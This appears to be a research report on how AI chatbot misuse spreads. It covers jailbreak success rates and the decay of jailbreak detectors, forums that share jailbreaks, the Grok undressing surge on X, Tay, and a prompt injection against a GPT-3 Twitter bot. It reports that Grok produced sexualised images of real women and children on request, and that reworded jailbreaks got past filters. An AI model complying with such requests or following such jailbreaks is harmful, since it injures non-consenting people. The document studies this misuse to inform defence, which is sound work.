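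| Version released in 2023 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

DAN had been public for at least five months when OpenAI released the June version, yet the jailbreaks worked almost as well as they had in March. Five of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

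In November the success rates fell sharply. The new version refused even simple sums when the request used one of the old jailbreaks, so OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. The model was no stricter about prohibited questions asked directly, and it now refused more often when a question came with a typical jailbreak than without one.

The safeguard was weak against new wording. When Shen and colleagues used software to make small changes to the blocked jailbreaks, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original prompt.

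Blocking known texts therefore mainly stops people who paste a jailbreak exactly as they found it. Someone who edits the text can often get through, and if they post the new version, others can paste it. A few such people might be enough to supply new versions to a community of thousands, and the 28 accounts that kept posting for over 100 days could have done so. To prevent this, the provider would have to find and block each new version before many people had copied it.

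### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet and colleagues studied how long a provider can rely on a detector, a separate program that checks each prompt before the chatbot answers it. They trained one on a month of data from early 2023. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Retraining the detector every week fixed most of this. With the detector set to flag only one in 1,000 harmless prompts by mistake, weekly retraining cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Nobody had to label the new prompts, because the detector learned from its own earlier decisions, which worked as well as human labels.

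This is good news for providers if jailbreaks really do change as gradually as they did in this dataset. But about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in it came from a simulation. The researchers couldn't use providers' records for privacy reasons, so they took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down. They then guessed how often people would have used each one. On each simulated day, the chance that a user picked jailbreak i from the m on the site was

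P(i) = φᵢ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ)

For half of the simulated users, the "novices", φᵢ was the jailbreak's upvotes minus its downvotes, and for the other half, the "experienced" users, it was how fast that number was rising. Suppose an old jailbreak has 900 net votes and is gaining none, while a new one has 100 and is gaining 20 a day. Novices would choose the old one 90% of the time and experienced users would always choose the new one, so the old one would account for 45% of use.

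These assumptions are plausible, but they don't measure what anyone did. People can use a jailbreak without voting for it, or vote for it without using it. The novices also keep choosing old favourites for as long as the votes last, which may make the simulated jailbreaks change more slowly than real ones. The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% could then understate how fast a detector goes out of date. Piet and colleagues also treated the day of a prompt's biggest vote as its first appearance and discarded the earlier votes, so their data can't show how a jailbreak first becomes popular.

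They accept that retraining would fail if a completely new kind of jailbreak appeared, so they built a second detector, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful questions. It missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) but caught some unfamiliar ones that the first detector didn't.

### From a forum post to private use

None of these datasets links forum posts to later private use, so we don't know how many people who read a jailbreak in a post try it.

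Piet and colleagues found a small amount of evidence on real use while removing jailbreaks from a sample of ordinary prompts. The prompts came from WildChat, a set of timestamped conversations between people and a chatbot on a public service. They ran the prompts through another model, read the roughly 1,200 that produced a toxic answer, and found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.3% of all the prompts in the sample. The true share could be higher, because this method misses jailbreaks that didn't work on the other model. People who use such a service also may not be typical.

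Researchers could search logs like these for the wording of jailbreaks with known posting dates and see whether use rises after each post. Providers could do the same with far more data. If a text appears in private chats only after someone posts it on Reddit, and then spreads to thousands of accounts within days, most of those users probably copied it from the forum or from someone who had read it there. A provider could also compare jailbreaks that reached a large forum with similar ones that stayed on a small Discord server, to estimate roughly how much the larger audience increases use.

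### Where jailbreaks first appear

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 distinct prompts between January and May 2025. They found 85 on Discord, 62 on Reddit, 36 on the software-sharing site GitHub and 15 on security forums. The paper reports that Discord "accounts for 42.9 percent of first-seen jailbreaks", but this figure only shows where the researchers found each prompt. They didn't track the prompts over time, so somebody may have posted them elsewhere first, and providers can't rely on the figure to decide where to look for new techniques. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak moving from one platform to another is a hypothetical example.

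The figure also depends on where and how thoroughly the researchers searched. They collected data from public English-language communities, so they would miss a jailbreak that began in a private group.

In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at Open Measures, a company that monitors online threats, says people discover jailbreaks on the forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He also calls X a gateway to the other platforms, though he says this is more his interpretation than something he measured. His account fits with how Discord users refined prompts together in 2023. If he is right, knowing which platform brings in newcomers matters more than counting where jailbreaks first appear, because people who would never join a Discord server to develop jailbreaks may still follow a link from X.

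### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a community devoted mainly to getting round the rules of other companies' chatbots. The technology news site PiunikaWeb reported that the community had over 229,000 members, about 17 times as many as in 2023. Users said that Reddit gave them no warning. The notice on the closed page cited only Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit. It didn't explain how the community had broken that rule.

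*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays a WIRED report about a Reddit thread where people swapped prompts for altering women's clothes in photographs with Google's Gemini. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini, and somebody did. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED pointed them out, and a spokesperson said that it had banned the community where they appeared. These posts may have contributed to the ban, but Mwende doesn't say that they did or name the community.

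X was tightening its rules at about the same time. Its new terms, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaking and allowed X to close the accounts of people who did it, according to PiunikaWeb.

The main question about such a ban is how much *displacement* it causes, meaning how much of the misuse moves elsewhere. PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling up Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms, but gave no figures or source. The most committed members may well have moved, since Discord already had plenty of jailbreaks in 2023. Casual readers seem less likely to have followed, because they would have had to find and join a server. If so, the ban may have led to fewer people coming across jailbreaks while making new ones harder for providers to find.

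Researchers could test this by checking whether jailbreaks that appeared on Discord after December 2025 took longer to reach public sites than earlier ones. A provider could also compare how jailbreak attempts by new users and by people who had used jailbreaks before changed after the ban. If only the new users' attempts fell, the forum probably did more to recruit beginners than to supply experts.

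### Whether shared jailbreaks still last

Some evidence suggests that jailbreak prompts copied from the internet work less often than they used to. Gasmi and colleagues tested their 198 prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and only 2% of attempts succeeded. Shen and colleagues found a much higher rate of 68.5% on GPT-3.5, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Gasmi and colleagues altered each prompt in 71 ways, and some of the changes may have stopped it from working. They also report success rates of 11% to 17% in a separate analysis of 22,152 tests, so the 2% is a rough figure.

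*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) also concludes that AI assistants are getting safer. But it finds that real jailbreaks are not much more complex than ordinary conversations, even in specialist communities, and that this hasn't changed over time. If better safeguards meant that only experts could still write jailbreaks, we might expect the prompts to have become more complex.

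Old jailbreaks can also come back with small changes. In June 2026 the British security company Mindgard said it had made GPT-5.4, a recent version of ChatGPT's model, produce violent and sexualised images by slightly altering a widely known prompt. OpenAI added safeguards, but the researchers then found other ways round them, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). The following month, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a jailbreak that had worked on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. A fix by one company therefore doesn't end a technique's usefulness, because people can take it to another company's chatbot. (Whether researchers should publish such findings is a separate question.)

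People who share jailbreaks seem to be adapting too. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes activity on forums, GitHub, Telegram and in direct messages from July 2025 to July 2026. Many early jailbreaks were unreliable, and users were moving from fixed texts to more flexible methods. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* found people discussing alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and offering jailbreaks for older Claude models on a Telegram channel. Bitsight and ZeroFox both sell security services, so they have a reason to emphasise the threat. A seller's claim to have a jailbreak also isn't evidence that it works.

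None of these reports measures how long a shared jailbreak keeps working, so we can't say how much sooner it now fails. An exact copy probably stops working sooner than it used to, while the idea behind it remains useful for longer. An old forum post would then be less useful to a beginner, who needs a prompt that works as written, but someone with more skill could still start from it. Beginners would also have a reason to pay for a current version, which may partly explain why people now sell jailbreaks on Telegram when they once gave them away on Reddit.

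## Grok on X compared with Grok in private

In early 2026, people used Grok to flood X with sexualised pictures of strangers. Most didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok complied with plain requests. The episode is the best available comparison between public and private misuse because the same company offered image generation through Grok's public account on X and through a private app and website. Several groups have counted the public account's images, but only the company knows how many abusive pictures people made in private.

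### The requests of May 2025

Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported on 6 May that Grok was publicly posting edited photos that undressed women. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, credits the discovery to Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. When users replied to a woman's photo with "remove her clothes", Grok posted a picture of her in underwear or a bikini in the same thread, though it refused to make anyone fully nude. This first wave seemed to involve only dozens of users, and the practice apparently became popular first in Kenya.

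On X, other people could easily see how the requests worked. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm* describes how somebody captured a series of requests in full and shared them on X, where many people condemned them. The fact-checking site DUBAWA found an altered picture that had 121,700 views by 24 May. If each view came from a different person, and those people copied the request as often as Facebook users copied links in the 2010 experiment, the picture would have led to about 200 more requests.

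After the press report, Grok soon began to refuse similar requests about images posted after 7 May, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. Complaints from the women had less effect. One told DUBAWA that she had reported the post asking Grok to undress her, but X replied that it didn't break the rules.

### The surge after 31 December

Grok's private side changed first, in August 2025, when its maker, xAI, released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode (PetaPixel, *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos*, 2025). The public account became a bigger problem in December, when more and more users asked it to undress people, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms.

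By 29 December, X had also introduced a feature that let users edit any photo on the platform without the poster's permission. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) says that the trend began with famous people and quickly spread to everyone else.

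Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) measured the surge for The New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose about fourteenfold, from 35,000 to 490,000. A chart in a reprint of the article, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, shows a peak of nearly 600,000 a day. The average was over 80% of that peak, so the number of images stayed high for most of the nine days.

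X then restricted the public account in two steps. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 or 15 January, it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

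### How many of the images were sexualised

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the images were sexualised pictures of women. Applying that share to all nine days gives about 1.8 million such pictures, or 200,000 a day.

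They don't give a percentage for the nine days before Musk's posts. But even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised pictures of women, the number of such pictures would still have risen almost sixfold. So harmless pictures made with a new feature can't explain the whole surge.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a period beginning on 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Center scaled this up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period:

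12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, chance could have moved the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which gives a total of about 23,000, but chance alone makes any total from 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Mistakes by the classifier could make either total wrong by more than chance would.

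*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first AI Forensics report, covered 25 December to 1 January. It analysed 50,000 posts on any topic that mentioned Grok's account and found that at least a quarter were requests for images. In a separate collection of 20,000 images that Grok had made, 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar results.

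The social media researcher Genevieve Oh counted the images Grok posted on X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Oh found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour and that 85% of its images were sexualised, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article.

| Source | Dates | Images examined | Result |
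|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% sexualised |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised images of women |
| Oh | 5 to 6 January | One day's images | 85% sexualised |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Not given | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |

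The percentages differ partly because the sources used different definitions. The Center included men and children and counted swimwear, while the Times counted only women. The results are closer when the definitions are more similar. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's collection, so about 43% of its images showed scantily dressed women, close to the Times's 41%. Oh's figures are harder to reconcile with the rest. If Oh's 6,700 images an hour were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 190,000 images a day. That is well under half of the Times's average, so Oh's data may have missed many images.

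None of these methods shows whether the person in a picture consented. A woman who asks Grok for a bikini picture of herself is counted the same as a woman whom a stranger used Grok to undress. Bouchaud's collection of posts gives a rough idea of how common each case was. About 95% of mentions of Grok were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to somebody else's post. These figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions, but they suggest that people seldom called on Grok under their own posts.

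AI Forensics' January measurement helps separate the effects of the two restrictions. Verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, the paywall would have cut the number of images by 78%. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to under 10%. A paywall wouldn't obviously change what the images showed, so this fall suggests that X had also started blocking requests for such images, at or slightly before its announcement. Under the same assumptions, the two measures together would have removed about 96% of the images of people in minimal attire.

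### Signs of copying

*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive images made in a single hour on 7 January. More than half used similar or repeated wording. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because the Centre found the requests by keyword search, which favours posts that resemble each other, and because people who want Grok to put a woman in a bikini are likely to ask in roughly the same words.

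Unusual wording is better evidence of copying, because people are less likely to come up with it independently. *Follow-Up* (2026), by Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI images, reports that odd phrases kept recurring. One of them also appears in Bloomberg's account of a 23-year-old student whose picture two strangers altered on New Year's Day. The first asked Grok to remove her boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second asked it to replace the bikini with something skimpier.

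Users often built in this way on one another's pictures, which they would not have seen in a private app. Copyleaks saw pictures of celebrities that began with swimwear and became more explicit as other users joined in. It took this as a sign of "collaboration and competition". Bouchaud described a teenager who posted a photograph of herself with a harmless request to Grok. Other users replied with a series of sexual and degrading requests, and Grok granted every one that the report lists.

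There is less evidence that users on X deliberately coached each other. As X blocked certain phrases, Copyleaks saw users switch to indirect ones, some of which still worked. Other users could have learned these phrases just by reading the threads. Deliberate advice seems to have been more common in closed Telegram groups, where people swapped tips for making sexual deepfakes.

Some people joined in for attention. Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025) traces the trend to adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who hadn't consented. The creators had done nothing wrong, but their posts showed other users what Grok would do and made such requests look normal. By 9 January, a sizeable part of the visible feed seemed to come from creators trying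 to profit from the surge, according to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal*. Some of the later images in the counts were therefore consensual.

Protesting in public sometimes made things worse. One influencer told Bloomberg that the pictures of her got worse after she defended herself on X. Sharp Daily retells a Reuters report about another woman whose protest led to more requests and more explicit pictures. The protests seem to have attracted imitators, perhaps because upsetting the women was the point. These are only two cases, and reporters may have chosen them because they were striking.

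Fear of exposure doesn't seem to have held back the most active users. Of the 20 accounts that made the most requests in CIR's data, 14 had joined X before 2025, so most weren't created for the purpose, though some may still have been anonymous. In Bouchaud's collection, 8,500 different users had requested the 20,000 images, an average of 2.4 each, so the abuse wasn't confined to a few heavy users. The collection was incomplete, however, and would have missed some of their other requests.

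### What people made in private

The private version of Grok produced material far more explicit than what the public account posted. AI Forensics and the magazine WIRED reported on 7 January that people were using it to make pictures and videos of full nudity and sexual acts. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, said people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

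AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 users' conversations with Grok. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates the analysis to 19 January. The overwhelming majority of the conversations contained nudity or sexual activity, but they may not be typical of private use. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose them, and outsiders can usually read only conversations that users have shared. The brief also doesn't give the number of nude people who were real, which matters because digitally undressing a classmate is very different from making an explicit picture of an imaginary adult.

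Nine Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, just as X was announcing its block on the public account, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

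X had therefore restricted what other people could see but left much of the capability in place. Conger and colleagues also reported on 22 January that the new limits didn't extend to the app or website. CIR found that after X introduced the paywall, anyone could still make such images on the website without paying or logging in. Grok did refuse some private requests, including one for a sexual image on 20 January from a reporter at Euronews Next, Desmarais's outlet.

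In June 2026, another WIRED investigation found explicit deepfakes of prominent women on Grok's website. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) says that xAI removed the pages WIRED had found. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports dozens of these images and publicly circulating guides to getting round Grok's restrictions. Outsiders could open the images, so a picture made away from X wasn't necessarily private. The number of images found is weak evidence of how many people were still making them.

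Grok produced more severe content in private at least partly because of xAI's choices. xAI gave the app a mode for adult content and set tighter limits on nudity for the public account, so we can't conclude from this difference that people ask for worse things in private.

### What caused the surge

Public visibility alone can't explain the surge. Grok had been replying in public since March 2025, and people had known since May that it would undress women, yet only dozens of users seemed to be asking for it then. But Grok began refusing within days of the May report, so we don't know how far the practice would have spread if Grok had kept complying.

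The new editing feature is one possible trigger. It had come out by 29 December, so it was available for at least the last two of the nine days before Musk's posts. Even if Grok made all 311,762 of that period's images on 29 and 30 December, it would have averaged about 156,000 a day, less than a third of the average after Musk's posts. The launch therefore didn't produce the full surge immediately. But people need time to discover a feature, and use might have kept rising without Musk's posts.

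Musk's posts are another possible cause of the surge. They showed a huge audience that Grok would make such pictures, and perhaps suggested that X's owner found them funny. The timing fits, but daily totals can't show whether requests jumped within minutes of the posts or grew as ordinary users joined in. The high average over the following week suggests that something kept the surge going after the posts were no longer new. It could have been imitation, or news coverage from which people who had never seen a Grok thread learned what the chatbot would do.

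Looser safeguards may have contributed too. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained in a meeting before the surge about the restrictions on Grok's image generation. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia, which sued over the images in November 2026, allege that Grok's makers deliberately gave it weaker safeguards to attract users. If Grok had recently started granting requests it used to refuse, many people could have discovered this independently.

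Engagement on X was also at a record high in the four days before 6 January, according to its head of product. The Grok trend may have drawn some of those users, but people were also discussing the capture of Venezuela's president widely on social media. More traffic would produce more requests of every kind, but not a fourteenfold increase.

Demand for such pictures existed before these triggers. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes the surge as an escalation of abuse that had gone on for years across the internet. Some Grok users may have switched from other tools because it was free and easy to use. PetaPixel relays reports that users were uploading photographs from elsewhere to X just so that Grok could alter them. They could have used a private tool instead, so they may have wanted the audience, or they may have known only about the public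 account.

Comparisons with other websites don't settle the matter either. Oh found that the other five leading sites for such pictures averaged 79 new ones an hour, compared with Grok's 6,700, but these counts leave out pictures that people made with a private tool and didn't share.

The private version of Grok may well have produced more abusive pictures than the public account. TechBriefly (2026) reports xAI's claim in February that Imagine had made more than 6 billion images in 30 days, or about 200 million a day. If one in 1,000 of those was a sexualised picture of a real woman, Imagine would have matched the public account's 200,000 a day during the surge. The true share could be much higher or lower. The two figures also cover different periods, and the Imagine total may include pictures that people made through X.

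After Grok's public interface gained a new feature and a celebrity publicly used it, visible misuse grew enormously within days, and users built on what they saw others do. We can't tell whether the same triggers would have had a smaller effect if Grok had answered only in private. X and xAI could use their logs to check whether people who had seen an undressing request in their feed were more likely to make one in the app afterwards than similar users who hadn't. They could also check whether abusive requests in the app rose when X restricted the public account.

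### How quickly the company reacted

The surge also shows that noticing public misuse early doesn't guarantee that it will be stopped early. Copyleaks published its first warning on 31 December, the day of Musk's posts, and French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, but X didn't restrict the account until 8 or 9 January. At the Times's rate of 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day, restricting it on 3 January would have prevented about a million of them.

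In May, by contrast, Grok started refusing within about a day of the first major report, when only dozens of people were involved. The abuse was equally visible in January, but X had more reason to hesitate then because Grok was drawing a lot of traffic. Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features on 7 and 8 January, according to Indicator. People can find misuse sooner when it is visible, but a company may still not act if the misuse comes with growth.

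Visibility also did little to help the people in the pictures. The student in Bloomberg's report and her friends told X about the altered images but never got a response, and the images were still up when Bloomberg published its article a week later. X eventually changed its behaviour, probably because of pressure from governments and journalists, who could see the whole surge and not just one woman's complaint. By 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had begun an investigation into X.

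People knew about the spicy mode in Grok's private interface from its launch in August 2025, but WIRED and AI Forensics did not document how explicit the results had become until January 2026. They were already examining Grok because of the scandal on X. The public abuse may therefore have exposed the private abuse, which might have stayed hidden for longer if Grok had never replied in public.

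## Other public chatbots and shared feeds

The Grok surge might have been specific to one company, one new feature and one famous owner. If public visibility generally makes misuse spread, other public systems should have had similar surges. Twitter users did overwhelm two earlier bots within a day. But Midjourney, an image generator that shows its users' work to others by default, seems to have had no comparable surge, and a private chatbot on a car dealer's website had a wave of misuse.

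| System | What other people could see | What they copied | Speed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Replies on Twitter and screenshots of private chats | A way to make the bot repeat offensive text | Hours | Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours |
| Remoteli.io's bot, September 2022 | Requests and replies on Twitter | A way to override the bot's instructions | Hours | It went offline the same day |
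| Midjourney, from 2022 | Prompts and images | Mainly ways to make better pictures | Not measured | No comparable surge |
| Sora app, from September 2025 | A feed of finished videos | Other users' videos, through remixing | Not measured | OpenAI closed it in April 2026 |
| Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, December 2023 | Screenshots | Requests that had nothing to do with buying a Chevrolet | About a day | The vendor shut it down on that dealer's site |

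### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated the slang of Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Tay produced about 93,000 tweets and that Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours because it had been posting racist and abusive messages. One message insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who campaigned against online harassment. Quinn posted a screenshot of it and complained that people had needed only hours to ruin the bot.

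Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, gives the most detailed timeline, based on threads from /pol/, a board on 4chan. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours, people provoked the bot more or less at random, which produced plenty of jokes but not its worst tweets. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally found a feature that made Tay repeat whatever they typed. By 16:55, somebody had posted instructions on /pol/, with an example of it working.

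This is one person's reconstruction, but Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, puts the first 4chan post at around 2 p.m. Eastern time, which matches the blog if the blog's times are Pacific. If the timeline is right, a crowd found the technique after most of a working day and then passed it on within five minutes.

Other people learned from Twitter itself. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that onlookers noticed what Tay would do and joined in. It names one such user. Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark for them until they tried the repeating feature.

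Private chats also helped the misuse spread. Know Your Meme counted more than 15 screenshots and 315 replies in the 4chan thread, and some of the screenshots came from Kik and GroupMe. Although anyone could watch the bot on Twitter, people also taught each other by sharing screenshots of private conversations.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft also admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for that attack. There was some coordination, since a 4chan post urged users to flood Tay with bigoted messages, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. But the onlookers in BuzzFeed News' account hadn't coordinated with anyone. A forum can organise an attack on a private chatbot as easily as on a public one, but onlookers can join in only if they can see the misuse.

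Microsoft had also designed Tay to learn from its conversations. If Tay picked up a slur from one user and repeated it to another, offensive tweets could multiply without users copying each other. BuzzFeed News and Neff and Nagy describe the episode roughly this way. The blogger did too at first, but withdrew the claim after finding no sign that Tay reused text that people had made it repeat. But some offensive tweets didn't involve the repeating feature, so the number of offensive tweets is a poor measure of how many people imitated each other. Neff and Nagy's sample of 1,000 tweets doesn't help measure this, because they used it to study what people thought of Tay.

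XiaoIce is a rough comparison for Tay. Microsoft built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on the Chinese networks Weibo and WeChat. BuzzFeed News reports that Microsoft never saw anything similar to what happened with Tay from its bots in China and Japan. Neff and Nagy call the Chinese networks "less public", which would fit the idea that visibility was to blame. But Weibo is similar to Twitter, and the countries also differ in censorship, language and online culture. Neff and Nagy put much of the blame on Twitter's culture of harassment and pranks.

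Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, started out on Kik in December 2016. An offensive reply there would usually reach only the person who provoked it, unless they shared it.

### Remoteli.io's job bot

Remoteli.io, a remote jobs website, ran a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to post cheerful replies about working from home. On 15 September 2022, a few users found they could make it follow their instructions instead of its owner's. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) reports that hundreds of people then tried the trick, mostly to make the bot say ridiculous things, and that it went offline late the same day.

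The programmer Simon Willison had coined the name "prompt injection" for this kind of attack a few days earlier. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) thought the episode demonstrated the attack's "virality", because the attack is fun and people who can't program can adapt examples they have seen work. This is close to a pure case of learning from a public thread. The request, the result and the bot's name were all in one place, and few people would be ashamed to join a harmless prank, so one example was probably enough for most people to try it.

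Some of them may have learned the method elsewhere, though. Researchers at the startup Preamble had published a paper on the flaw days before, and the data researcher Riley Goodside had drawn wide attention to it on Twitter. As with the tetracycline advertisements, this publicity could have led many people to try the method independently. But they probably found out about this particular bot from each other's tweets.

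Willison told Ars Technica that such attacks probably don't matter much if only the user sees the output, apart from an occasional embarrassing screenshot. That is reasonable for a bot that promotes remote work, but not for a system that makes intimate images or helps with fraud, because its private outputs can hurt other people.

Both Tay and the job bot were offline within a day, while X took eight or nine days after Musk's posts to restrict Grok's public account. One likely reason is that Tay and the job bot mainly embarrassed the organisations that ran them, whereas Grok's pictures mainly hurt strangers and brought X traffic. Companies may therefore react fastest to visible misuse when it harms them.

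### Learning from visible prompts on Midjourney

Early users of Midjourney typed their prompts into shared chat rooms on Discord, where the resulting pictures also appeared. Publishing was the default even for users who worked alone. Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private* warns that anything people make, including in direct messages with the bot, can appear on the Explore page of its website. Subscribers to the Pro and Mega plans can hide their work with Stealth mode, but Midjourney's *Stealth Mode* explains that pictures they make in a public Discord channel remain visible to others there.

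In *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender (2022) describes trying to learn text-to-image generation from Twitter, where people posted their pictures but often withheld the full prompts, sometimes as trade secrets. On Midjourney he could see everyone's prompts beside the results, which made the community "a vast social learning resource". He was a participant and didn't measure anyone's learning, and he joined only in mid-March 2022, the last of the six months his study covered. Still, his experience fits the distinction between seeing an output and seeing the request that produced it.

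Visible prompts can still be hard to learn from. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) notes that a stream of messages from many people is a bad place to study anything specific, so enthusiasts wrote separate guides for beginners. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (2022) leaves open whether the community as a whole was learning.

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) studies prompts posted in one of Midjourney's channels for newcomers between 23 January and 1 March 2023. The dataset has 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users, after removing prompts that weren't in English and prompts that included pictures. The paper groups these into 107,051 "threads", each consisting of one user's attempts at the same picture, and treats a request for a larger version of a picture as a sign that the user was satisfied.

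The prompts behind these satisfying pictures were slightly longer than the others (16.7 words compared with 14.8). They also contained slightly more "magic words" (10.9% of words compared with 9.6%), such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which describe nothing in the scene but supposedly improve the result. In the 645 threads with at least ten attempts, users who started with long prompts tended to shorten them, users who started with short ones tended to lengthen them, and both groups ended up near the same length.

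Don-Yehiya and colleagues say that these effects are statistically significant but "not large". A model that saw only the text of a prompt correctly guessed whether the user had been satisfied 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More importantly, the study measures how each user adapted to Midjourney's output, which could happen just as well in a private app. The only hint that users copied each other is the magic words, which people in the online community had recommended to each other.

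The same data, which include times and anonymised user identities, could provide a better test. Researchers could check whether people active in the channel just after an unusual phrase first appeared were more likely to use it later than people who arrived the next day. If they were, that would be fairly direct evidence that people copy prompts they happen to see.

### Why Midjourney had no comparable surge

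Don-Yehiya and colleagues found nothing offensive in the prompts they checked by hand, although users could have learned to make abusive images from visible prompts as easily as they learned to make art. The check was small and covered a single channel, so it can't rule out abuse elsewhere. Still, a similar check of Grok's replies in early January 2026 would have found sexualised pictures almost at once. This difference has several possible explanations, and nobody has tested them against each other.

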